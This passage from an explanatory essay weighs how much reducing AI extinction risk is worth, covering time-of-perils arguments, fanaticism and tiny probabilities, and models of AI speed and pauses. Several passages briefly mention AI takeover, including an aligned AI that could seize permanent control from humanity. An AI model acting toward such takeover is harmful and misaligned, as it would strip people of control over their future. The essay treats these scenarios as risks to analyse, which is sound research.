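Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% in every century after that. A 1% cut now lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19.8%, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80% chance of getting through the next century. If it does, it can expect about 10,000 more. The cut is worth about

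0.002 × 0.8 × 10,000v = 16v.

If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth 0.01v. With ten billion lives per century, that is 100 million lives instead of 160 billion.

In general, if the perilous period lasts N centuries and the safe future after it is worth V_safe, the cut is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The first term is the gain during the perilous period, which can never exceed fv. Any very large value must come from the second term, which shrinks quickly as N grows because a reduction now is wasted if humanity dies out in a later perilous century. The table gives the value of a 1% cut when the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century.

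| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16v | 0.09v | 0.04v | 0.01v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 1.6v | 0.8v | 0.28v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 0.01% | 16v | 8.2v | 2.7v | 0.3v | 0.01v |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life may follow, it makes sense to try very hard to survive. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

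When the perilous period is short, higher risk makes a proportional cut more valuable again. If there are two perilous centuries with a 2% risk in each, a 1% cut is worth about 2v, an eighth of what it is worth when the risk is 20%. A commenter on an earlier version of Thorstad's paper pointed out that the value keeps rising until the risk per century reaches about 1/N, where N is the number of perilous centuries. For two centuries, that is 50%.

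For AI, the dangerous period might be much shorter than two centuries. If all the danger came from a transition period that ended within this century, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth about 100v, whether the risk started at 2% or 20%.

### Why the danger might end

A fall from 20% to 0.01% would make the risk 2,000 times smaller. New technology created most of today's danger, and future technology will probably be more powerful, so Thorstad thinks anyone who expects such a fall needs to explain why it would happen.

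One explanation, from the astronomer Carl Sagan and later from Ord, is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds that this explanation lacks detail. For example, a more united world would give more weight to dangers that threaten everyone, but a government that already represents 5% of the world's population would have only 20 times as many people to care about if everyone united, and China and India each have more than 15%. Thorstad also doubts that economic growth will make societies safe, partly because protective technology can itself be dangerous, as with equipment for deflecting asteroids, which could also push one towards Earth.

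Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 over a hundred years, compared with a total risk of one in six. An AI system that had taken over Earth would be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but Thorstad expects building them to take many millennia.

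Aligned AI could explain a much larger fall. A commenter on the earlier version expected aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI, and thought it could then enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. In the commenter's view, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop pandemics, and local production would let industry recover from disasters. The commenter thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach such a stable state. Another commenter added that a misaligned system appearing later would face an established aligned system that was at least as capable.

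Thorstad's two main papers do not examine this explanation. *High risk, low reward* sets it aside in a footnote because it raises questions about AI that are hard to settle in one paper. Its criticisms of explanations based on wisdom, growth and space settlement therefore do not apply to the view that AI will end the danger. In an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad discussed a separate argument against the singularity hypothesis, the prediction that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. But AI could end the time of perils without accelerating in this way, if it became good enough at protecting people within a century or two.

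It's harder to see how the protection would last. One participant in the discussion doubted that an AI system would keep good values for millions of years or cooperate with the systems of distant colonies. Such protection could also be dangerous, since an AI system that could stop every government from building dangerous weapons for a billion years might also be able to take control from humanity permanently, which would itself be an AI catastrophe.

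### A small chance of lasting safety

The time of perils can dominate the calculation even for someone who isn't confident in it. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* assumes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first. Together, these lower the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, which changes little if the starting figure is the essay's estimate of 10^52 future lives.

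The next table applies this reasoning to the example with two perilous centuries. It assumes that the risk stays at 20% forever if the time of perils hypothesis is false.

| Credence in the time of perils | Value of a 1% cut if later risk is 0.01% per century | Value if there is no later risk for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8v | 8,000v |
| 10% | 1.6v | 1,600v |
| 1% | 0.17v | 160v |
| 0.1% | 0.03v | 16v |
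| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01v | 0.17v |

A 1% credence in lasting safety makes the cut in risk 17 times as valuable as it would be under constant risk, even with the less hopeful assumption about later risk. Someone could rule out a large value only if they were almost certain that lasting safety will never come.

Thorstad answered this argument in the discussion of the earlier version. He conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong form of the hypothesis would often give an astronomical value, and then made four points:

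- **Other doubts reduce the value further.** A credence of one in 100,000 removes five zeros from the value. Doubts about the moral theory, or about whether the future would be good, may remove more. In the 2025 interview, Thorstad described a planned book that combines many such modest objections to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a top moral priority.
- **The danger may return.** Risk might fall and then flare up whenever someone invents another destructive technology.
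- **The hypothesis needs evidence.** Showing how useful a small credence would be does not show that anyone should have it.
- **The starting probability is very low.** Few quantities rise sharply, then drop almost to zero and stay there forever. Without a specific argument, Thorstad might put the chance of this below one in a billion.

The possibility of renewed danger greatly reduces the value of cutting risk now. If the risk returned to 20% in one century out of every hundred, a safe future would last about 500 centuries instead of 10,000, and the value of the 1% cut would fall from 16v to less than 1v. Lasting safety therefore requires a way to handle technologies that nobody has invented yet.

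The claim about the starting probability is weaker. One commenter replied that risk must have been low for most of human history, since people are still here, and that it seems high now. Risk could then stay high or fall again, and the commenter thought neither outcome strange enough to justify odds of a billion to one against a fall. A second commenter pointed out that if large changes in risk are rare, the present danger may well persist. The first commenter partly agreed, but thought this could justify odds of perhaps 10 or 1,000 to one against the hypothesis. Thorstad's position has also softened. The earlier version, Thorstad (2022), called the hypothesis "probably false", while *High risk, low reward* says only that it is not well supported.

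A large value requires a reasonable chance of a time of perils, in which the same world is dangerous now and safe later. Being unsure about the level of risk is not enough. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 40% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The average risk now is about 20%, and it will seem to fall over time because a humanity that survives is probably in the safe case. A 1% relative cut in this century's risk is still worth only 0.01v, because nearly all the added survival is in the dangerous case, where the future is short. Multiplying the average reduction of 0.2 percentage points by the long future that survivors can expect would wrongly give about 12v.

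Aligned AI is the best candidate for such a change, so the case for counting future generations depends more on AI than Bostrom's calculation suggests. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* noted that the argument now works only if powerful technology, used well, can remove all other risks. People who doubt this have less reason to value reductions for the sake of the distant future. They may still support a measure because it benefits people alive today, and Thorstad acknowledges that this alone may make some measures worthwhile.

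Anyone who relies on the lower rows of the table also has to decide whether to act on such small chances at all.

### The quality of the surviving future

The calculations so far treat every surviving future as equally good. MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2025 that the quality of the future matters as well as survival. A civilisation might last for millions of years under a dictatorship, or create vast numbers of digital minds and treat them badly.

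A simple way to include future generations is to multiply the probability of survival, S, by the average quality of surviving futures, Q, measured as a share of the best that humanity could achieve. In a hypothetical example where S is 80% and Q is 25%, the expected value is 20% of the best possible future. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 25%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.25 percentage points of value, while raising Q by one point adds 0.8.

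Bostrom's calculation therefore overstates the value of a reduction if it assumes that survival leads to an excellent future. Work on survival may still be better than work on quality, since a point of quality may be much harder to gain than a point of survival. People can also disagree about what a good future is, while almost everyone would count extinction as a disaster. If the average surviving future contained more suffering than happiness, however, Q would be negative, and preventing extinction would do harm by this measure.

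The size of the loss also depends on what would replace humanity. After an AI takeover, digital minds might survive for a very long time. If their future were worth 10% of the best possible one, preventing a takeover would gain 15 points of value in the example instead of 25. The gain would be more than 25 points if the AI systems created a world full of suffering. Thorstad's models leave out what would replace humanity because they treat every catastrophe as extinction.

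Some partial reductions in risk also change the quality of the surviving futures. Suppose strict central control of AI adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, but also makes it more likely that a small group will rule permanently. In the example, the benefit disappears if the average quality of surviving futures falls from 25% to 24.7%. A fall that small is hard to predict, so the choice between two measures that reduce the risk equally may depend on who would hold power afterwards and whether later generations could correct their mistakes. These considerations would matter more if AI enforced the same rules for a billion years, because it could preserve bad rules as reliably as good ones.

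## Very small chances of making the difference

Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk of catastrophe from 12% to 2%. If their contributions are equal, each person lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100,000. The group removes most of the risk, but if any one member had done something else, the outcome would almost certainly have been the same.

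Both facts can hold if survival depends on an unknown threshold, as with the bricks in the flood wall. Whether each member still has a good reason to contribute depends on how people should treat very small chances.

### Expected value and fanaticism

Under expected value theory, people multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. With eight billion people alive, one chance in 100,000 of preventing everyone's death is worth 80,000 lives. Each of the 10,000 therefore has a strong reason to act, even without counting future generations.

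The theory does not distinguish between two kinds of small chance. A drinking-water rule that lowers each American's risk of death by one in a million will almost certainly prevent a few hundred deaths. Lowering the risk that all Americans die together by one in a million reduces expected deaths by the same amount, but will almost certainly prevent none. Doubts about acting on tiny chances concern the second case.

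Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives an extreme example. A donor with $2,000 can give it to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The alternative is research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson uses the name fanaticism for the general claim:

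For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a value V so large that an ε chance of getting V is better than getting v for certain.

If value can grow without limit, expected value theory implies fanaticism, since a probability ε of value V is better than a certain value v whenever V is above v/ε. The numbers in discussions of extinction can come close to this. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes an estimate of 10^24 future people and assumes that $4,000 spent on bednets saves one life. Spending the $4,000 to lower the risk of extinction by one in 10^24 would then be just as good.

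### The devil's tickets

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

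Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond. The first is to take every trade, which they call reckless and Wilkinson calls, roughly, fanatical. The second is to refuse one of the trades however large the next prize is, which they call timid. The third is to accept that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

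The most natural reason for timidity is that value has an upper limit. How much it matters to help people today would then depend on how much good already exists elsewhere. If distant galaxies had contained enough happy lives long ago, total value would be near its limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter. A limit also leads to extreme caution. Suppose a coin toss gives a person either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery, and the value of ten billion happy years is close to the limit. The person should then refuse to make the happy life 10^70 times longer if that would also make the possible misery one second longer.

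Recklessness also has troubling implications. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could either build a superb utopia or look for a way to create infinite value, which they are almost sure is impossible. If they are reckless, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the search and never stop. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that fanatics today would likewise have to act on every slight difference in the probability of infinite value. The consequences may be less strange in practice, because a surviving and flourishing civilisation is probably best placed to find infinite value if it exists. But then the main reason to prevent a catastrophe would be the remote chance of infinite value rather than the billions of deaths.

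Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. Wilkinson proves that anyone who rejects it must either let an arbitrarily small difference in probability outweigh any difference in value, or sometimes change their mind about a long shot when all the values at stake are multiplied by the same number.

Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone rejects a long shot but doesn't know how much good happened there. For some kinds of uncertainty, adding this unknown amount to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. The person must then prefer the long shot, even though they know they would reject it again if they learned the true history, whatever it was. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational.

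But fanatics can have a similar problem. The St Petersburg game pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so every result is finite but the expected value is infinite. Someone with tickets for two separate games should consider them equally good. Yet once they see what one ticket has won, they will want to swap it for the other, whatever the result. Russell (2021) concludes in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principle behind the Indus Valley argument is inconsistent with fanaticism, although a restricted version of it does support fanaticism. Wilkinson's case therefore shows that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but it doesn't show that they are worse than the drawbacks of accepting it.

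### Ignoring chances below a cutoff

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Monton named this Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the naturalist Buffon later set the cutoff at 1 in 10,000 because that is about a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying in the next 24 hours, which he does not worry about. But the fact that people ignore a risk this small doesn't show that they are right to ignore it.

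Monton also argues that a person lives only once and makes too few choices to expect long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral choices, and across all of them some long shots will succeed. This reply works well for separate gambles, such as research projects on thousands of different diseases, but less well for extinction, because everyone trying to prevent it is betting on the same event.

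If the 10,000 AI safety workers use Buffon's cutoff, they can defeat their own purpose. Suppose each contribution costs $1,000 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. Each person treats that chance as zero and keeps the money, so the risk stays at 12%. Together they save $10 million and give up a reduction of ten percentage points, worth 800 million expected lives, which none of them would call negligible. Petra Kosonen raises this kind of objection. She argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who ignore tiny probabilities should still care about the far future.

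*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends cutoffs by saying people should judge repeated or joint actions together. The risk of dying in a car is roughly one in a billion per mile, so a driver who applied a cutoff at the start of each mile might never wear a seatbelt. Over a lifetime of driving, the risk is about 1 in 100, which is worth acting on. Similarly, a $10 donation could count as part of everything humanity spends on preventing extinction. A commenter objects that drivers control their own later journeys, while a donor has little influence over what other people give. Which group to count is also unclear, since the same donation could belong to a campaign of 50 people, whose joint effect is below the cutoff, or to a worldwide effort far above it.

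A better solution is to apply the cutoff to the probability of each outcome instead of to one person's chance of making the difference. If a contribution lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 12% to 11.999%, neither probability is small enough to ignore, so the contribution counts in full. It is ignored only if the contributor lists "my work is decisive" as a separate possibility.

A general weakness of cutoffs is that their results depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Every order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet one of them will certainly occur. To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest arranging the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, where the combined probability is below the cutoff. The ends still count for breaking ties. Even then, a chance just below the cutoff of creating 10^80 lives is no better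 than a chance just above it of creating one. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to ignore leads either to fanatical choices of its own or to circular preferences.

Despite these problems, a cutoff on outcomes shows which arguments depend on remote possibilities. Someone who thinks humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever reaching lasting safety would ignore that chance under Buffon's cutoff, along with the billions of years of life that might follow. But they would still count a tiny reduction in a large risk to people alive today.

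### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets people be cautious without ignoring anything. The outcomes are arranged from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and P₃ of getting at least u₃. Then

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the improvement's probability and r rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

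Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* describes a choice between two sites for a bird reserve. The first will certainly attract 10 new species. The second has a 60% chance of attracting 20 and a 40% chance of attracting none, so its expected number is higher, at 12 species. But if r(p) = p² weights the probability, the second site's value is 0.6² × 20 = 7.2, which is less than 10, so the cautious person chooses the first.

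This kind of caution can make a small contribution to AI safety more valuable. If catastrophe has a utility of 0, survival has a utility of 1 and the chance of survival is S, the cautious value is S². Raising S from 88% to 88.001% then counts for 1.76 times as much as in ordinary expected utility, while the same increase from 10% counts for only a fifth as much. Buchak's formula still allows fanaticism. It gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of a prize a weight of only 1 in 10 billion, but a large enough prize can make up for the low weight.

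The result can be very different if survival might be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that preventing extinction makes a long happy future more likely, but can do the same for a long miserable one. In an invented example, extinction has a utility of 0, a happy future 1 and a miserable future −1. Surviving futures are happy 60% of the time, and a measure cuts the risk of extinction from 50% to 40%.

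| | Extinction | Happy future | Miserable future | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| After | 40% | 36% | 24% | 0.12 | −0.29 |

The measure raises expected utility but lowers the cautious value, because the cautious person gives so much weight to the extra chance of misery. This result depends on the numbers. If the risk of extinction falls from 20% to 10% instead, the cautious value rises from −0.31 to −0.30. If 90% of surviving futures are happy, the cautious person favours both measures.

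In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew shows that such caution can even favour causing extinction sooner. Many readers will conclude from this that one of the argument's moral assumptions is wrong, and Pettigrew does not say whether they should. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very cautious person might do better to reduce the dangers that future people will face than to prevent those people from existing.

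Buchak thinks people should be cautious by default when they choose for others. But *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that this default does not extend to choices that affect who will exist, because a person who exists in only some of the possible futures has no overall gamble to be cautious about.

Pettigrew's argument is also weaker when applied to AI catastrophe than to painless extinction. If an AI takeover could itself lead to vast suffering, preventing it might make the worst outcome less likely, and caution would then favour prevention.

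### Wanting to have made a difference

Some people worry more about wasting their own effort than about the state of the world. They would rather save ten people for certain than take a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion, even though the second option saves 80,000 in expectation. If all 10,000 AI safety workers choose this way, each is sure to have achieved something, but together they save only 100,000 people and leave everyone facing a 12% risk of catastrophe that they could have reduced.

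Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this preference conflicts with benevolence, the wish for the world to be better. They show that the preference can make whole groups fail in this way and can also lead one person acting alone to choose an option that is plainly worse for the world.

Suppose a village faces a flood. Without help, either nobody or ten people will survive, and the two outcomes are equally likely. One rescue plan would save ten additional people in either case. A second plan would save 21 additional people if nobody would otherwise survive, and one if ten would.

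| | If none would survive | If ten would survive | Possible numbers of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | Saves 10 | Saves 10 | 10 or 20 |
| Second plan | Saves 21 | Saves 1 | 11 or 21 |

A rescuer who dislikes risk to their own impact may prefer the first plan, because it is sure to save ten. But the first plan gives even chances of 10 or 20 survivors, while the second gives even chances of 11 or 21. Anyone who cares only about how many people live should choose the second, however much they dislike risk.

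The wish to make a difference can still be useful, since it may lead people to check whether their work is effective or keep them motivated through a long career. It becomes harmful when it makes them prefer a small certain achievement to a much better chance of a good outcome for everyone.

### What matters for a government and for one person

Most of these problems hardly affect a government that faces a 5% risk and can lower it by one percentage point. That reduction is 100 times Buffon's cutoff and would save 80 million lives in expectation, so the government need not rely on vast future populations or accept fanaticism. Pettigrew's argument still applies to governments, and equally to individuals, because it concerns how good survival would be rather than how small the chance of securing it is.

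A government can also face very small chances when it divides its budget into projects. A $10 billion programme might lower the risk by only three in a million, well below Buffon's cutoff, and still be worth its cost to people alive today. An official who rejected every such programme because it fell below the cutoff would repeat the mistake of the 10,000 workers, although a government can avoid that mistake more easily because it can approve the programmes together.

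For an individual, how small the chance is matters less than whether their choice depends on it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 100,000. A $10 donation would then have about a one in ten trillion chance of preventing extinction. If only people alive now count, AI safety would cost $12,500 per expected life saved, about three times the essay's figure for bednets. A donor who accepted these numbers would have reason to prefer AI safety only if they also counted future generations, and they would then have to decide how far to trust tiny chances of enormous benefits.

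However, the median estimate for technical safety research was $27 million per 0.01-percentage-point reduction in risk. At that price, preventing extinction costs about $34 per expected life saved, counting only people alive now, so the donor can prefer AI safety without giving any weight to the distant future. The donor's choice may therefore depend more on how well the work reduces risk than on which theory of small probabilities is correct.

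## How speed and delay change the total risk

Some proposals for reducing AI risk would change how fast AI develops instead of adding a protection. A slowdown gives researchers more time to make each new system safe. It also prolongs people's exposure to the systems that already exist and delays any protection that better technology would bring. The total risk falls only if the gain in safety is greater than the risk added by the longer exposure and the delayed protection.

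### When faster growth lowers the risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines how the growth of technology as a whole affects the chance of extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. It concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. An earlier draft (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the model in detail.

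The draft begins with state hazard alone. The hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A, and its sum over time is

H = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at A) dA.

Each level of technology adds to H its hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so doubling the speed of progress halves H. If progress stops while the hazard is above zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

This argument for speed has two conditions. The hazard must eventually fall towards zero, because otherwise a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, even after a temporary burst of growth. Protective technology must also speed up when dangerous technology does. In one of the draft's examples, the hazard is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks in proportion to one over time squared, however fast the technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, H stays finite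 and humanity may survive. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI may resemble this example, because companies can speed up AI more easily than laws, institutions or the understanding of how models work.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let a government buy safety. It limits people to a share x of the consumption that technology makes possible, and the hazard is

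δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard, which rises with better technology and falls with stricter limits. Because β is larger than α, a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all further gains on safety would become safer. A poor society accepts the danger because extra consumption matters a lot to it. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they accept stricter limits. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1.

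With γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and a hazard of 0.1% a year today, the chance of lasting survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points, but a leap that added one point of risk from AI would more than cancel this gain. As wealth grows, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4% a year and takes more than 170 years to halve. That is too slow to help in a transition of a few years, unless AI also makes the economy grow many times faster.

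According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considered a 2020 version of this model the best argument for the time of perils. Thorstad objected that it tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying dangers probably come from technology. The later drafts answer that objection by letting technology raise the hazard directly. They still assume that governments choose the best policy for their citizens, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. That assumption is a weak point because governments now spend very little on AI risk.

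The last addition to the model is danger from progress itself, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk and which corresponds to step hazard. Suppose this hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time, so the total transition risk stays the same. Faster growth lowers this risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, for instance because several new systems at once overwhelm the people checking them.

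Government policy can change this threshold. If society has already begun to restrict technology, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk when β is 2, γ is 1.5 and ζ is below 5. Greater danger leads to stricter limits, and the model assumes that a single sacrifice covers every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for pathogens fits this assumption, but safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore draw only limited lessons from this part of the model.

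State and step hazard pull in opposite directions when ζ is above 1. In the invented example below, ζ is 2.

| Speed | H from state hazard | H from step hazard | Total H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
| Normal | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Double | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Four times | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Double speed is the safest of these options. If state hazard instead contributed 0.01 and step hazard 0.04 at normal speed, half speed would be safest.

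2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, in which they write that the safest growth rate stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". 2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation less safe, but the result does not show this. It shows that stopping growth forever is not the safest option. The safest rate may still be lower than the present one, and people can slow AI without slowing vaccines.

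### What a pause does in Gan's model

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, nobody learns to make a given technology safer just by waiting. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds such learning to a model of AI development. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the most advanced AI, from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The state hazard is h(F), and the step hazard is k(F) multiplied by the speed of progress. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which scales down both hazards. A year of safety research at the normal pace adds about 1.03 units to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of F to 36% of what it would have been.

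At full speed, a single developer goes from 0 to 1 on the capability scale in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe, or an H of 1.39. Three quarters of that H comes from the second half of the scale, which takes only the last three months. A pause at the start, when the state hazard is low, therefore adds little risk. In a simplified case where computing power does not grow during the pause, waiting a year adds about 0.02 to H but cuts the amount from the rest of development from 1.39 to 0.49, so the total risk falls to 40%.

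However, Gan chose the pace of safety learning to produce that 40%. The figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause together. The group was judging a different policy, a government cap on the risk that companies may take. Gan's model therefore assumes that delay makes AI safer, and can show only what would follow for two rival countries if that is true.

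In the two-country version, a follower starts six months behind the leader, copies some of its advances and learns about safety half as fast. The next table gives the probability of catastrophe when the follower keeps racing. The leader and follower columns show which country the catastrophe starts in, assuming the danger ends everywhere once the leader reaches F = 1.

| Leader's policy | From leader | From follower | Total if first arrival ends the danger | Total if both must finish |
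|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for research, 25% for safety | 4% | 64% | 67% | 67% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Researchers may use only older models | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |

The leader's pause reduces risk mainly because it moves computing power from capability research to safety, which more than doubles the pace of learning. If the leader gives that computing power to customers instead and does no dedicated safety research, a 12-month pause leaves a 71% risk.

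A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 27%, only two points below the risk when the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, because a leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. These benefits shrink if AI develops more slowly to begin with. When Gan doubled the full-speed development time to 36 months, a 24-month joint pause left a 26% risk, compared with 87% for a race.

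Gan's step hazard is proportional to speed, so the equation adds no extra danger for rushing. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, and development can go faster afterwards than it did before. If ζ is above 1, that restart would be more dangerous than these figures indicate.

### Why it matters whether the first arrival ends the danger

The 7% figure for a 24-month joint pause assumes that the first country to reach F = 1 makes everyone safe, perhaps by using its AI to defend against other systems. If both countries must complete their own development, the same pause leaves a 79% risk, because the follower also goes through the most dangerous levels, with much less safety knowledge than the leader. Under the more hopeful assumption, the follower never gets through all of those levels.

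The model leaves out how the leader would end the danger from the follower. The leader might share a safe system, or it might stop the follower by force, which could start a war or give one government lasting control.

If the first arrival does not end the danger, helping the follower develop AI safely becomes much more valuable. If the leader pauses for 12 months and both must finish, the risk is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower programme but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

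The leader's best speed also depends on when the danger ends. If it ends with the first arrival, a leader that gives 5% of its computing power to research faces a lower total risk than one that gives 0.85%, because the follower adds less risk before the leader finishes. If both must finish, the slower leader has the lower risk, 67% instead of 86%, partly because the follower has more time to learn about safety.

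Domestic limits can raise the global risk in a similar way. A monthly limit on risk would lower the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if no other country were developing AI. If a follower is racing, the same limit raises the global probability from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader little early on, when systems are weak, and most near the end, when the hazard is high. The follower then catches up, and two countries have very dangerous systems instead of one. Making researchers use older models has the same drawback. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period and avoid much of this problem.

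These results show that a government should test a rule against a rival's likely progress before counting a reduction in its own companies' risk as a reduction in global risk. They do not show that domestic regulation is generally harmful, because they cover only particular rules under invented conditions.

### Growth against extinction

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI, so the safest speed may not be the best one. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, summarises a model by Jones from the same year in which society decides how long to run a form of AI that brings fast growth but carries a constant risk of extinction. If the growth rate is g and the annual risk is δ, society should stop when

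value of a year of life / annual consumption = g/δ.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times average annual consumption, and the ratio rises as people grow richer. If AI brings 10% growth at a 1% annual risk, growth divided by risk (g/δ) is 10, which is above six, so the AI is worth turning on. If the risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, and society should never turn it on.

The best length of time to run the AI depends mostly on γ. If γ is 1, the rule implies running it for 40 years, after which people are 55 times richer and have faced a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk is 4.4%. The difference is even greater if AI could produce infinite consumption. When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption is worth only a finite amount, but when γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit and people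 should accept almost any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones found that people should accept a much higher risk if AI would also lower mortality, because additional years of life lose value more slowly than additional consumption.

Houlden's extension allows a pause during which safety research reduces the later annual risk. A six-month pause that cut this risk by 5% or 10% usually lowered welfare because it delayed growth. It raised welfare only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the pause cut the risk by 10% or society weighted the future nearly as much as the present. Houlden later found an error in the code for choosing the best pause length, and the corrected version favours a pause in cases where the original did not.

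### Bostrom's case for moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. If they can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it immediately at a risk x of killing everyone raises their life expectancy when

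(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

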